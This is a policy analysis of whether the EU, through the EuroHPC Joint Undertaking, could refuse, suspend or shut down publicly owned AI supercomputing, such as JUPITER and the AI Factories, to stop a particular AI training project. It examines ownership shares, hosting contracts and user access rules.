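# EuroHPC AI Factories and AI Gigafactories: can the EU withhold publicly controlled AI computing?

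## Europe's public AI computers and the ways they could be withheld

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is an EU body in Luxembourg that buys and funds public supercomputers and allocates computing time on them. Scientists use the machines for work such as climate modelling and drug design. Since 2024 the Joint Undertaking has also been responsible for providing computers for training AI models, and since January 2026 for supporting much larger, mostly private sites called AI Gigafactories. Public money and public ownership give the EU some say over who uses these machines, but it is less clear whether they give it the power to stop an AI project by withholding computing time.

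The Joint Undertaking's members are the EU, the Participating States (the EU and non-EU countries that have joined) and three industry associations. The European Commission lists these associations as the European Technology Platform for High Performance Computing, the Big Data Value Association and the European Quantum Industry Consortium. There were 38 Participating States in June 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026). By November, EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* page listed 39: all 27 EU member states and 12 others, including Canada, Israel, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom.

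The Commission and each Participating State send one representative to the Governing Board, which decides on strategy, funding and purchases. An Executive Director manages the organisation from day to day. The Board also makes quite specific decisions. Those listed for November 2026 on EuroHPC JU's *Documents* page include approving the projects chosen in one round of very large computing allocations and launching a tender for a new AI supercomputer in Poland.

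The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026) allows the Union to contribute up to €4.12 billion. About €2.14 billion of that comes from the Digital Europe Programme, €1.66 billion from the research programme Horizon Europe and €320 million from the Connecting Europe Facility, which pays for networks. The Participating States must together contribute at least as much as the Union. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) estimates total investment in supercomputers and AI Factories at around €10 billion for 2021 to 2027.

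### From supercomputers to gigafactories

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, created the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking in 2018 and refounded it in 2021. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (Council of the EU, 2021), the Joint Undertaking exists until the end of 2033, places its supercomputers in EU member states and entrusts each one to a hosting entity, the organisation that houses and runs the machine. An amendment of 17 June 2024 added AI Factories to its tasks and took effect on 9 July (EuroHPC JU, 2024). Regulation 2026/150 added gigafactories and has applied since 20 January 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

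Throughout these changes, the Joint Undertaking's mission has been to supply computing and widen its use, but the Council left the Union some influence over that use. The recitals of the 2021 regulation, which are explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, say that use of the machines should focus on civilian applications. They also say that the Joint Undertaking should grant direct access at the Union's request in emergencies and in cases the Union considers essential for its security and defence. These passages concern giving computing time to a chosen user, but when a machine is full, that means taking time from someone else.

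An AI Factory is a public AI supercomputer, or the AI part of a larger one, together with supporting data facilities, training and programming help. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)29* describes an AI-optimised supercomputer as one designed primarily for training large general-purpose models and emerging AI applications. By June 2026 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking counted 19 AI Factories in 16 countries, with €2.6 billion of investment. The EU can pay up to half the cost of buying and running a factory's supercomputer, according to the Council of the EU. The Joint Undertaking owns the machines wholly or in part.

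In January 2026, three of the nineteen AI Factories relied on supercomputers already in the main building programme, six were lending out older systems while they waited for new ones, and ten had a new system still to come, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update*. The eight supercomputers then in operation held 30,324 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training), some of them several generations old. Three further machines were due to add another 27,104. One of the three, JUPITER in Germany, ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, while France's Alice Recoque will arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

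There are also 13 AI Factory Antennas, seven in EU countries and six in other countries, including the United Kingdom and Switzerland (ERA Portal Austria, 2025). An antenna gives a country's companies and researchers advice and remote access to a supercomputer at an AI Factory elsewhere. It doesn't need its own supercomputer, so its users depend on decisions made at the host site.

The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) defines an AI Gigafactory as a large facility able to handle very large AI models at every stage, from development to serving users. The Council judged AI Factories suited mainly to "middle-range AI models" and expected the next generation of frontier models to need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful factories have. The Joint Undertaking expects the largest factories to have around 25,000 advanced processors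 each. Its targets for finished gigafactories follow the same ratio, with at least 75,000 H100-equivalents for a medium site and 100,000 for a large one. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) A medium site could open with only 25,000, roughly level with a large AI Factory.

The EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will cost €4–5 billion, which is too expensive for the EU to build them the way it builds supercomputers. The EU covers up to 17% of the investment in a site's computing equipment, either as part-owner or by buying computing time in advance. States at least match that, and a consortium of companies and investors pays the rest. The call for seven sites opened on 30 July 2026, as reported in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Bids for the three large sites closed on 3 December,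 and bids for the four medium ones close on 4 February 2027. As of 6 December, the JU had not selected any sites.

### How a training run occupies a cluster

Training a large model is a calculation spread over a cluster of thousands of linked chips. The developer's software puts a copy of the model on each chip, or a slice if the model is too large, and divides a batch of training text among the chips. Each chip calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, should change to predict its share of the text better. The chips exchange these results over a fast internal network, apply the combined change and take the next batch. They repeat this step many thousands of times over weeks or months. Because each step needs results from all the chips, one broken chip can halt them all.

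A team reaches the cluster through user accounts, and its project gets a fixed number of computing hours. The team submits its work as jobs to a scheduler, a program that manages the queue, assigns chips as they come free and ends each job when its time runs out. Public supercomputers commonly limit a single job to a day or a few days, so a two-month training run on such a machine has to be split into a series of jobs.

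A training run can continue across several jobs because the software regularly saves a checkpoint to disk, containing the model's parameters and the running averages that the training method carries from one step to the next. Each new job loads the latest checkpoint and continues from there. Developers would need checkpoints even if nobody interfered with them, because hardware often fails. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours. The run still did useful work more than 90% of the time.

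A checkpoint is also small compared with the machine that produced it. A common training setup saves about 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the working copy, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages. For a model with 70 billion parameters that makes

70 × 10⁹ × 14 bytes ≈ 1 terabyte,

which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry out of the building in about a quarter of an hour.

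### Refusing, suspending, shutting down

"Withholding" computing time can mean three different acts, and they do very different things to a run.

The mildest of the three acts is to refuse new access. A team without an allocation cannot submit jobs, so its run never starts on that machine. A team that already has one is unaffected until its hours or its contract run out, when its chain of jobs ends at the last checkpoint. The largest ordinary allocations last 12 months, so a refusal to renew could take most of a year to have any effect. Refusing access is also the most ordinary of the three acts, because the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking awards much of its computing time by competition and routinely turns applicants down. By January 2026 it had awarded some 145 million node hours (a node is one server in the cluster) to 2,334 projects.

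Suspending a user's running work is faster. The operator can freeze a job, which leaves it in memory and keeps its chips occupied, or cancel it and free the chips for others. It can also hold the team's next job in the queue, if a day's delay does not matter, or block the team's accounts, provided it also ends the jobs already running. The direct loss is whatever the chips have computed since the last checkpoint. For a run on 4,000 chips that saves its state every hour, that is at most 4,000 chip-hours, and 2,000 on average. Whether the team keeps its files matters far more. If the operator also cuts off the team's storage, a team with no copy elsewhere loses months of work, while one that copied out a checkpoint the night before loses a day's work and its place on the machine.

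Shutting down the whole machine has the same effect on the target, but it also stops the computing jobs of every other user, including weather and climate projects, university groups and small companies. Destination Earth, the EU's project to build a digital simulation of the planet, could be among them. In October 2026 the Board endorsed computing time for it for 2027 and 2028. A full shutdown makes sense mainly when nobody can identify the problem job, or when the staff no longer trust the scheduler and the accounts.

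None of these acts destroys a checkpoint that the developer holds somewhere else. With the checkpoint, the code and the training data, the team can resume on any cluster with enough suitable chips. The move may take substantial engineering work, which a well-funded developer can do. The Joint Undertaking's machines use both Nvidia and AMD chips, and software tuned for one make often needs adapting for the other. If the model is already finished and copied, stopping the training cluster comes too late to prevent its use, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Withholding one machine therefore ends a project only when the developer cannot get comparable computing anywhere else or cannot retrieve its files.

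### Why computing power looks like a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues (2024), is the standard account of how AI could be governed through its hardware. An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms almost for free and hide them on a disk, but chips are physical objects that sit in large buildings and draw a lot of electricity, so outsiders can find them. Authorities can count the chips and estimate how much computation they perform. Whoever controls the chips can deny them to a particular person, because a chip running one job is not available for another. A handful of companies dominate the supply chain. Sastry and colleagues saw three uses for these properties: finding out who is developing what, directing resources towards work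 that society wants, and enforcing rules against developers who break them.

Later in 2024, Heim, with Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues, applied the argument to cloud companies in *Governing Through the Cloud*. A company that rents out chips already knows who its large customers are and how much they use. It could keep records for a regulator, check customers' statements and cut off those who violate the rules. The operator of a public supercomputer is in much the same position, and usually also has an application describing the project. Neither can tell what a job is for from the number of chips it uses.

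Sara Hooker raised a related doubt in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the link between the amount of computation and a model's danger is uncertain and keeps changing, partly because better methods get more out of the same chips. Sastry and colleagues had also warned about efficiency gains, and about the risks that clumsy controls pose to privacy and the distribution of power. Hooker's objection applies mostly to using computation as a measure of risk. An authority with other grounds for stopping a particular run can still do so by taking away the chips, but it cannot rely on a run's size to decide which one to stop.

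The general argument about computing power also depends on someone controlling the computers. At a private cluster that is the owner or operator, and a government that wants to stop a run has to find a law that lets it order them to act. A public AI Factory is owned by an EU body, which might only need to instruct its own contractor. But the EU may own only a minority of the equipment in a Gigafactory, or none. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece by the digital-policy organisation Open Future, describes the public money as "guaranteed demand", and a customer has less control over a supplier than an owner has over a machine. Does public ownership or public funding, then, give the EU enough control over computing power to use it directly against a particular project?

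## JUPITER and the AI Factories: computers owned by an EU body

Public ownership is most likely to give the EU control over computing at Jülich in western Germany, where the Joint Undertaking owns JUPITER. JUPITER was the most powerful supercomputer in Europe when it opened in September 2025. It contains about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines a general-purpose processor with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. The gigafactory tender counts it as about 24,000 H100-equivalents. Researchers use it for physics, chemistry and climate simulations as well as for training AI.

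### Who paid for JUPITER and who runs it

The Joint Undertaking signed the purchase contract with Eviden and ParTec in October 2023. The budget for buying, delivering, installing and maintaining the machine was €273 million, according to EuroHPC JU's *Procurement contract for JUPITER, the first European exascale supercomputer, is signed* (2023). The Joint Undertaking agreed to pay half, and the German federal research ministry and the science ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, the state in which Jülich lies, a quarter each. The French site Enerzine gives a total of €500 million for the system, divided in the same proportions, which probably includes running costs.

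Two German ministries paid half the cost of JUPITER, but the Joint Undertaking owns the whole machine (EuroHPC JU, *JUPITER*, 2025). Under the 2021 regulation, a supercomputer of this class has only one owner, although slides from Jülich by Badwaik and Bode (2025) list the ministries as buyers alongside the Joint Undertaking.

The Jülich Supercomputing Centre, an institute of the research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich, runs JUPITER from day to day. It hosts the machine on behalf of the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, an alliance of Germany's three national supercomputing centres. JUPITER's administrators work for Forschungszentrum Jülich, a limited company owned 90% by the federal government and 10% by North Rhine-Westphalia. These two governments also paid for half of JUPITER.

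Forschungszentrum Jülich also provides the site, the cooling and the electricity. The Helmholtz Association, to which the centre belongs, announced in *One Step Closer to Exascale* (2022) that JUPITER would run on green power, and the centre plans to heat campus buildings with the machine's waste heat. Everything needed to stop a job or switch the machine off (the power supply, the scheduler and the user accounts) is in Jülich, while the Joint Undertaking's office is in Luxembourg.

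In March 2025 the Joint Undertaking also chose Jülich to host an AI Factory. The factory has about €55 million from the Joint Undertaking, the federal research ministry and the science ministries of North Rhine-Westphalia and Hesse, according to JARA's *Europe's AI Booster*. The money pays for support for companies and for JARVIS, a specialised module that gives users cloud access to AI models. Cancelling a training job on JUPITER's main chips would not by itself interrupt a finished model running on JARVIS.

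### All of the machine, half of the time

The Joint Undertaking owns JUPITER but is not entitled to decide who uses all of it. Under the 2021 regulation, the Union's share of access time on a machine of this class matches its share of the total cost of ownership (the purchase price plus running costs), up to a limit of 50%. The Council of the EU gave the rest to the country that hosts the machine, or to the group of countries that paid for it together. The Union can therefore allocate at most half of JUPITER's time, equivalent to 12,000 of its 24,000 chips running all year. The Joint Undertaking and the Gauss Centre manage the allocation together.

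The Governing Board decides who has rights to the Union's share of computing time, while Germany, as the host country, runs its own selection process for the rest. This division weakens the power to refuse new access. A team that the Joint Undertaking turns down can still apply for German time if it meets the German conditions, and its jobs may then run on the same chips.

The Board can also set general access conditions for EuroHPC supercomputers, with special ones for particular kinds of user or application. The Council tied this power to the article on the Union's share, so a general condition probably could not exclude a user whom Germany had admitted to its own share of the time. But the requirement that use of the machines focus on civilian applications covers all of JUPITER, including Germany's share.

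In the recitals of the 2026 amendment, the Council of the EU invited member states to lend the Joint Undertaking some of their own time on AI Factories, mainly for start-ups and small companies. Lending is voluntary and limited to time that a state has not already promised to someone else. This also suggests that owning a machine does not let the Joint Undertaking command the national share, since it would otherwise not need such loans.

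The EU could displace an AI project faster by using its right to direct access for emergencies, security and defence, because the Executive Director must grant this access on request. But the EU would need a real emergency user with enough work to fill the chips, and Germany could argue that its own half is exempt because the right is part of the rules on the EU's share.

The 2021 rules limit commercial work to 20% of the Union's time, or 10% of JUPITER as a whole. Companies pay market prices for this time and compete for the equivalent of about 2,400 chips, averaged over the year.

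### Which machines the Joint Undertaking owns outright

The Council set different ownership rules for different classes of supercomputer. A high-end machine can perform at least 10¹⁸ calculations per second (exascale), and a mid-range machine is at least a tenth as fast. According to the text on EU Monitor, the 2024 amendment created a separate class for AI-optimised machines, which the Joint Undertaking must buy and own.

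| Class | Owner | Maximum EU share of purchase cost | When ownership can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end, such as JUPITER | Joint Undertaking | 50% | Five years after the acceptance test, at the earliest |
| AI-optimised, such as MeluXina-AI | Joint Undertaking | 50% | Five years after the acceptance test |
| Quantum | Joint Undertaking | 50% | Four years after the acceptance test, at the earliest |
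| Mid-range, such as Daedalus | Joint Undertaking and the funding states | 35% | After full depreciation |
| Industrial-grade | Joint Undertaking, alone or with private partners | 35% | Four years after the acceptance test, at the earliest |

Most AI Factories will use machines that the Joint Undertaking owns outright. Pelegrin (2026) counts 15 new AI-optimised supercomputers and one major upgrade across the 19 factories. The list in Axner (2026) includes the Dutch and Luxembourg AI Factories. The Joint Undertaking has ordered MeluXina-AI for the Luxembourg factory from E4 Computer Engineering. The upgrade is to MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. An upgrade belongs to whoever owns the original machine, so it gives the Joint Undertaking no more control than it had before.

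The first calls limited the EU's contribution to each new or upgraded machine to €200 million, with possible increases (EuroHPC JU, 2024). The host country must pay the rest. At Stuttgart, the Joint Undertaking bought the HammerHAI supercomputer from HPE in March 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026), and the university's computing centre, HLRS, signed a hosting agreement to operate it. As at Jülich, the EU body owns a machine that a German public institution hosts.

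Daedalus in Greece is different because the Joint Undertaking shares ownership with public authorities that cover at least 65% of the cost. The Greek research network operator GRNET hosts the machine, which was inaugurated on 19 October 2026. Daedalus is a mid-range machine, so the EU could contribute at most 35% of the cost and receives at most 35% of the computing time. If the Joint Undertaking gave an instruction about a job on the other states' time, it would therefore be acting as a minority owner without rights to that time.

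Outright ownership is also temporary. Five years after a high-end machine passes its acceptance test, the Governing Board may transfer it to the host, sell it to someone else or have it dismantled. AIwire (2024) reports that AI-optimised machines can also be transferred to their hosts after five years. JUPITER opened in September 2025, so a transfer is unlikely before 2030. Machines that arrive in 2027 could be transferred from 2032, the year before the Joint Undertaking is due to close.

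A host that takes over a high-end machine must pay its residual value. For mid-range machines, the Joint Undertaking calculates residual value by spreading the cost evenly over five years, so a €10 million EU share is worth €4 million after three years and nothing after five. The Joint Undertaking's share then passes to the host, and the Joint Undertaking no longer has ownership rights to use against a project, even if the computer is still running.

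### What the owner can require of the host

The Joint Undertaking has no staff in the machine room, so it has to rely on its contract with the host. It signed JUPITER's hosting agreement in December 2022, according to the European Commission's *Hosting agreement signed for Europe's first exascale Supercomputer* (2022). The 2021 regulation lists subjects that every hosting agreement must cover, including liability, service quality, access conditions, security and audits. The list does not include emergency stops, but the parties can add other subjects. In 2024 the Council added to the list "specific conditions" for hosts of AI-optimised supercomputers, and a stop clause would fit naturally there.

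The Governing Board approved two model agreements for AI Factories on 20 December 2024, one for new AI-optimised supercomputers and one for upgrades. Any new host that wants different terms needs the Board's approval. The published decision, EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 67/2024* (2024), lists both models as annexes but does not include their text. According to a copy of the call on FASI, if a host already had an AI-ready machine, the Joint Undertaking instead amends its existing agreement, and applicants accept the model terms in advance.

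An older model contract, EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2023), is public. It dates from December 2022 and covers co-owned mid-range machines. It is evidently adapted from the Daedalus contract, since one paragraph still names GRNET. The clauses below come from this model, so the notice periods and sums for JUPITER and the AI Factories may differ.

**Instructions.** The host operates the machine "in the name and on behalf of" the Joint Undertaking and must apply the Board's rules to the Union's access time. If the Board changes those access rights, the Joint Undertaking must tell the host at least 15 working days before the period of use begins. That notice period suits changes for the next round of projects, but not for a job that is already running. The main text gives the Joint Undertaking no express right to have a running job stopped.

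The drafters did expect the Joint Undertaking to give some instructions, because the host is not liable for incidents or damage that result from them. But the same clause requires the host to act without delay to restore the machine after any such incident, which makes sense if the instruction was a faulty technical specification but is awkward if the Joint Undertaking deliberately ordered a shutdown.

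**Security.** The host must prevent unauthorised use "by all reasonable means". It manages the user accounts and must have systems for authenticating users, monitoring traffic and restricting physical access. This duty is probably the Joint Undertaking's best basis for stopping a project quickly. If the Board validly withdrew a project's right to Union time, any further use would be unauthorised and the host would have to end it. The argument fails for a project on German time, because Germany granted the project's right to use that time.

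After its first three months, the machine should be fully usable more than 97% of the time, which allows less than 22 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. Unscheduled outages should total no more than seven days a year. Cancelling one team's jobs would barely affect these figures, because everyone else could carry on. A full shutdown would affect them, but downtime that the Joint Undertaking itself causes does not count against the host. The host can also take the machine down for emergency maintenance without notice.

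The service terms offer less support for keeping a developer from its files. The host must let users retrieve their results and keep backups for at least a month. Unless the user's own terms set a different rule, a team whose job has ended could therefore expect to copy out its last checkpoint.

The host must record who uses the machine and for how long, report on usage every month and send the Board an audited account each year. If the Joint Undertaking asks for an audit of user access, the host must keep the records online for at least 90 days. Inspectors can visit the site, but must give seven calendar days' notice and cause as little disruption as possible. These rights would help the Joint Undertaking establish afterwards whether a host had obeyed an order, but they do not give it live control of the scheduler.

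**Damages.** For serious or repeated breaches, the Joint Undertaking can claim

0.20 × cost of a computing hour × hours of breach,

up to €1 million in a calendar year. That would be less than 0.4% of JUPITER's €273 million contract. The host's total liability can rise to the residual value of the machine, and there is no limit if it acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which might well describe a deliberate refusal to carry out a valid order. But the Joint Undertaking can recover only losses that it has suffered. If a job it wanted to stop ran for another month, the owner might have lost very little money, whatever the danger from the model.

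The Joint Undertaking can terminate the agreement if the host does not correct a serious breach within 60 calendar days of a written notice. Unless the parties agree otherwise, termination takes effect only when the supercomputer has left the host's premises. The host must help move it to a new site with as little interruption as possible. Moving a water-cooled machine the size of JUPITER would be a major engineering project. The Joint Undertaking can use termination to replace a bad operator, but it would do almost nothing to stop a particular training run.

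### An order from Luxembourg

Under terms similar to the 2022 model, the Joint Undertaking could stop an AI project on JUPITER within minutes if the project was using Union time and Jülich agreed. An administrator would cancel the project's jobs and block its accounts. Jülich would have good reasons to agree, because the Joint Undertaking owns the machine, pays up to half of its running costs and helps decide where future machines go. The centre would probably want the order in writing, to show that any loss to the user resulted from the owner's instruction and not from the centre's own mistake.

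The user might struggle to find someone to hold responsible. Under the 2021 regulation, the Joint Undertaking is not liable for damage from the host's operation of the machine, and under the model agreement, the host is not liable for damage from the Joint Undertaking's instructions. A court would have to decide whose act had caused the loss. Before acting, a cautious host could ask the Joint Undertaking to promise to cover its costs, and that negotiation could take longer than cancelling the job.

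The Joint Undertaking would find it harder to stop a project that uses Germany's share of the computing time. It could argue that Jülich runs the whole machine on its behalf and must therefore follow its instructions. Germany could answer that a Council regulation gave it that share, and that the Joint Undertaking cannot take it away through a contract with Jülich. Germany's argument looks stronger, at least when the project is lawful and does not threaten the machine. In practice, the Joint Undertaking would have to persuade the German authorities as well as the host.

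If Jülich refused a valid order, the Joint Undertaking could not carry out the order itself. It would send a formal notice and wait ten days for a reply, then send a second notice and wait another ten. Before cutting payments, it would have to give Jülich ten more days to comment, so about a month could pass before the refusal cost Jülich anything. A claim for damages under the formula involves a separate 30-day period for comments. The Joint Undertaking would gain the right to terminate after 60 days, but a two-month training run could have finished by then.

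The parties must try to settle a dispute amicably before taking it to the General Court of the EU. The court can order interim measures, which might produce a result sooner than the contract's own procedure, but Jülich's staff would still have to carry them out. The Joint Undertaking could also put pressure on the host through its maintenance contract with the machine's suppliers. Without repairs, JUPITER would gradually become less useful, which would hurt every user and might take weeks to affect the one project in question.

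Jülich, by contrast, can stop a job without the Joint Undertaking's help, because its administrators can cancel the job and its technicians can cut the power. If they were responding to a break-in or a dangerous fault, they could rely on the security and emergency maintenance clauses. If they stopped a job on Union time simply because they disapproved of the project, they would breach the agreement, and the Joint Undertaking would have to go through the same slow procedure to try to get the job restarted.

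The German government could intervene as a shareholder in Forschungszentrum Jülich, which is a limited company. Shareholders in such companies can generally give managers instructions, although a research centre's statutes may protect its scientific independence. The federal and state ministries also pay half of JUPITER's costs and could withhold the money, though this might break a commitment to the Joint Undertaking. For example, the Czech education ministry is a party to EuroHPC JU's *Side Agreement to the Hosting Agreement No 01/2023 LUMI-Q*, which covers the state's financial contribution to a quantum computer in Czechia. A breach of such an agreement could lead to a court case, but that would not give the Joint Undertaking the staff or electricity to keep JUPITER running.

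## A company training on an AI Factory: how access is granted and withdrawn

Jülich's administrators can cancel a job within minutes, but they and the Joint Undertaking need a reason they can defend if the user objects. The most obvious source is the terms a company accepts when it applies to the Joint Undertaking for computing hours, and again when the host opens its account.

### Access modes and prices

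The Joint Undertaking has four access modes for AI work, three for companies and one mainly for scientists. Small projects get access faster and with less scrutiny.

| Access mode | Intended users | Size | Duration | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Start-ups, small companies and beginners | Small, on one machine | 1–3 months | First come, first served; access within 2 working days |
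| Fast Lane | Start-ups and small companies with some experience | Up to 50,000 GPU hours, on one machine | 1–3 months | First come, first served; approval within 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with larger models or applications | More than 50,000 GPU hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | Expert panel; two cut-off dates a month |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Researchers, public bodies and companies in EU-funded projects | Fixed amount | 6 months | Expert review; access within a month of the cut-off |

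EuroHPC JU sets out the terms for companies in *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* and *AI Factories Access Calls*. Bayern Innovativ, a Bavarian innovation agency, gives the possible durations of Large Scale access. Scientists apply under a separate EuroHPC JU call (2025).

A full Fast Lane award, spread over three months, keeps about 23 chips busy:

50,000 GPU hours ÷ (91 days × 24 hours) ≈ 23.

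That is enough to adapt an existing open model to a new task, but far too little to train a large one from scratch. Large Scale covers anything above the Fast Lane limit, which can range from a project that uses six chips for a year to one that uses hundreds.

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) limits industrial innovation to 30% of the Joint Undertaking's share of computing time, and AI for science to 25%. If the Joint Undertaking applied the 30% limit to each machine, all the companies in the industrial modes would share at most 3,600 of JUPITER's 24,000 chips.

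Start-ups and other small or medium-sized AI companies pay nothing for computing time. Other companies can pay for the time they use, according to *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, published by LUMI, the EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. Under the EU's general definition, a small or medium-sized company has fewer than 250 staff and stays below a limit on turnover or assets, so a successful AI developer can become too large for free access.

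Axner (2021), in *EuroHPC JU systems access policies and procedures*, described the first access policy's terms for paying customers. The Joint Undertaking would calculate a price for using each machine from its total cost of ownership and spend the income on running costs. Paying customers were exempt from expert review but had to use the machine for civilian purposes. The policy excluded countries and people under an EU embargo.

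To qualify for the free industrial modes, a company must be in an EU member state or a country associated with a relevant EU programme. The eligible countries depend partly on the age of the machine. For supercomputers acquired before 2020, EuroHPC JU lists 44 eligible countries and territories, 17 of them outside the EU, including Tunisia, Israel and the United Kingdom. For newer machines, the country must be in the EU or associated with the Digital Europe Programme or Horizon Europe, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*.

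### From the form to the first job

Suppose a start-up in Turin wants to train a model that summarises medical records. It applies for 200,000 GPU hours on Leonardo in Bologna, which the Italian AI Factory was offering in January 2026. EuroHPC JU's (2024) call for an earlier AI access mode describes in detail what happens to such an application. The current Large Scale and science modes also rely on expert evaluation.

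The start-up fills in an online form and attaches a project plan. The Joint Undertaking's peer-review office checks the paperwork, and an outdated template is enough for a rejection, although the company can apply again at the next cut-off. CINECA, the computing centre that runs Leonardo, then assesses whether the project is technically feasible on its machine. If CINECA decides it is not, the application fails regardless of the project's merit.

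Two independent experts then score the project from 0 to 5 on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality of the plan. To pass, it needs at least 3 on each criterion and at least 10 in total. The Joint Undertaking gives time to the projects that pass, in the order they applied, until the hours for that round run out. A project that fails gets no time, even if the machine has unused hours.

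Some applicants can skip this evaluation. Winners of challenges run by the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, an EU funding scheme for start-ups, get direct, priority access to the industrial modes. Projects with EU research funding get the same in the science mode. In these cases the Joint Undertaking relies on an earlier assessment by another EU programme, which may have considered quite different questions.

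Under the 2024 call, the standard award on Leonardo was 50,000 node hours. Each node has four GPUs, so this equals the Turin company's 200,000 GPU hours, or about 23 GPUs running for a year. When the company accepts an award online, the peer-review system notifies the host, which contacts the company about opening accounts. CINECA gives each user a username and a link to set up a password and two-factor authentication.

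In Slovenia, HPC Vega's *EuroHPC Access* describes a similar procedure. The user submits a data protection form and the public half of a login key, and the support team copies the key to the server that checks users' identities. If the Joint Undertaking later revoked the award, someone at the host would have to disable the account or remove the key.

The Turin start-up still needs CINECA's written authorisation to load medical records onto CINECA's machines. The user rules published by CINECA (2024) require this for all personal or sensitive data, which includes medical records. The start-up can then copy its data to Leonardo and submit its first job.

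A company could also apply through the Regular and Extreme Scale modes, which mainly serve conventional supercomputing. Their allocations last a year, but a decision takes up to four months for Regular and six for Extreme Scale, according to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*. The Governing Board approves the final selection for Regular projects and the largest ones, according to decisions EuroHPC JU published in 2026.

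### What users promise

AI Factory users must acknowledge the computing time in their publications, take part in events that publicise the results and submit a report when the allocation ends. Under the 2024 call, the report was due within three months. If a team did not submit it, the Joint Undertaking could bar every member of the research group from future applications. The Joint Undertaking could also publish the report and the names of the team members a year after the allocation ended.

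The 2024 applicants also promised not to use their results for military purposes. That promise covers the finished model, so it still applies after the training run. But a company that broke it would probably do so after its allocation had ended, when the Joint Undertaking could no longer withdraw computing time. The Joint Undertaking could still refuse the company's next application or go to court.

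As host, CINECA adds its own conditions. Users may use their accounts only for the purpose for which they were granted, and may not let anyone else use their usernames. They must also accept that CINECA's policies may restrict access for citizens of certain countries, so an eligible Italian company could have an employee who is denied access because of their citizenship.

### Grounds for refusing or ending access

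CINECA's rules apply to everyone who uses its machines, whether their computing hours come from the Joint Undertaking or Italy. The 2024 call and CINECA's rules contain the following grounds.

| Ground | Consequence | Who decides | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant is in an ineligible country | Refusal | Joint Undertaking | EuroHPC JU |
| Project is not technically feasible | Refusal | Host | EuroHPC JU |
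| Scores are too low | Refusal | Independent experts | EuroHPC JU |
| Team has not submitted its final report | Possible bar on future applications | Joint Undertaking | EuroHPC JU |
| Software threatens the security of the system | Suspension, or a ban on the software | Host | CINECA |
| Use is illegal, breaches a licence, disturbs other users or is "not allowed by the EU AI act" | Written notice, then possible loss of access | Host | CINECA |
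| Hours have run out, the account has expired or its purpose no longer applies | End of access | Host | CINECA |

The host makes nearly all the decisions about a project already under way. CINECA first notifies the user of an infringement in writing. It can withdraw access if the infringement continues, if it finds others, or if the first is serious enough. To act on a security threat, it needs only a "reasonable opinion" that a program is dangerous to the system. It also excludes liability for damage users suffer from service interruptions, which makes acting quickly less risky for it.

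Failure to use the hours is a weaker ground for withdrawing access. Under the 2024 call, a team that could not use its time because of a technical problem had to tell the peer-review office before the allocation ended, and could then ask for an extension. Under CINECA's rules, a team that does nothing loses its right to compute when the account expires.

When an account expires normally, CINECA keeps the username active for a limited period, which gives the user time to collect files. It warns the user a month before the username expires and deletes the data in the user's personal workspace afterwards. The rules do not guarantee this period to a user whose access CINECA has withdrawn as a sanction. Under the rules, however, the data belong to the user, so a company that CINECA had locked out would have a good argument for getting its last checkpoint back.

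### Whether a dangerous model breaks the rules

The grounds in CINECA's rules and the 2024 call concern eligibility, quality, security, misuse and paperwork, and none depends on how dangerous the model would be. If a company described its project accurately and did not use Leonardo to attack anyone, it might be able to train a model that gives expert help with cyberattacks without triggering any of these grounds. The promise about military use would not help either, because it would allow a hazardous civilian model, even though it would rule out a harmless spelling checker for an army.

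The reference to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, looks more promising because the Act bans certain practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and imposes duties on providers of the most capable models. But it largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it does not forbid a training run merely because the finished model might be dangerous. If a developer had ignored a duty that did apply, CINECA would still have to establish the breach itself or wait for a regulator to do so.

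CINECA could still rely on some vaguer language in its rules. Its list of unacceptable uses includes activities that cause it "material or moral damage", and the list is not exhaustive. CINECA could argue that training a notorious model on Leonardo harms its reputation. It can also change its rules at any time, provided the change is reasonable, and users who disagree may stop using the machines. A company in the middle of a training run would presumably reply that a new rule aimed only at its project is not reasonable.

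The Joint Undertaking has more freedom before it awards the hours. An expert who thinks a project is dangerous could give it less than 3 for innovation and impact, and failing one criterion is enough for rejection. The current science call also emphasises "ethical Artificial Intelligence", although its three award criteria are the same as in 2024 and do not mention safety. But the Playground mode has no competitive selection, only eligibility and technical checks, and Fast Lane is also first-come, first-served. Adapting an existing model for harmful purposes takes far less computing than training a new one, so such a project might fit into the modes with the least scrutiny.

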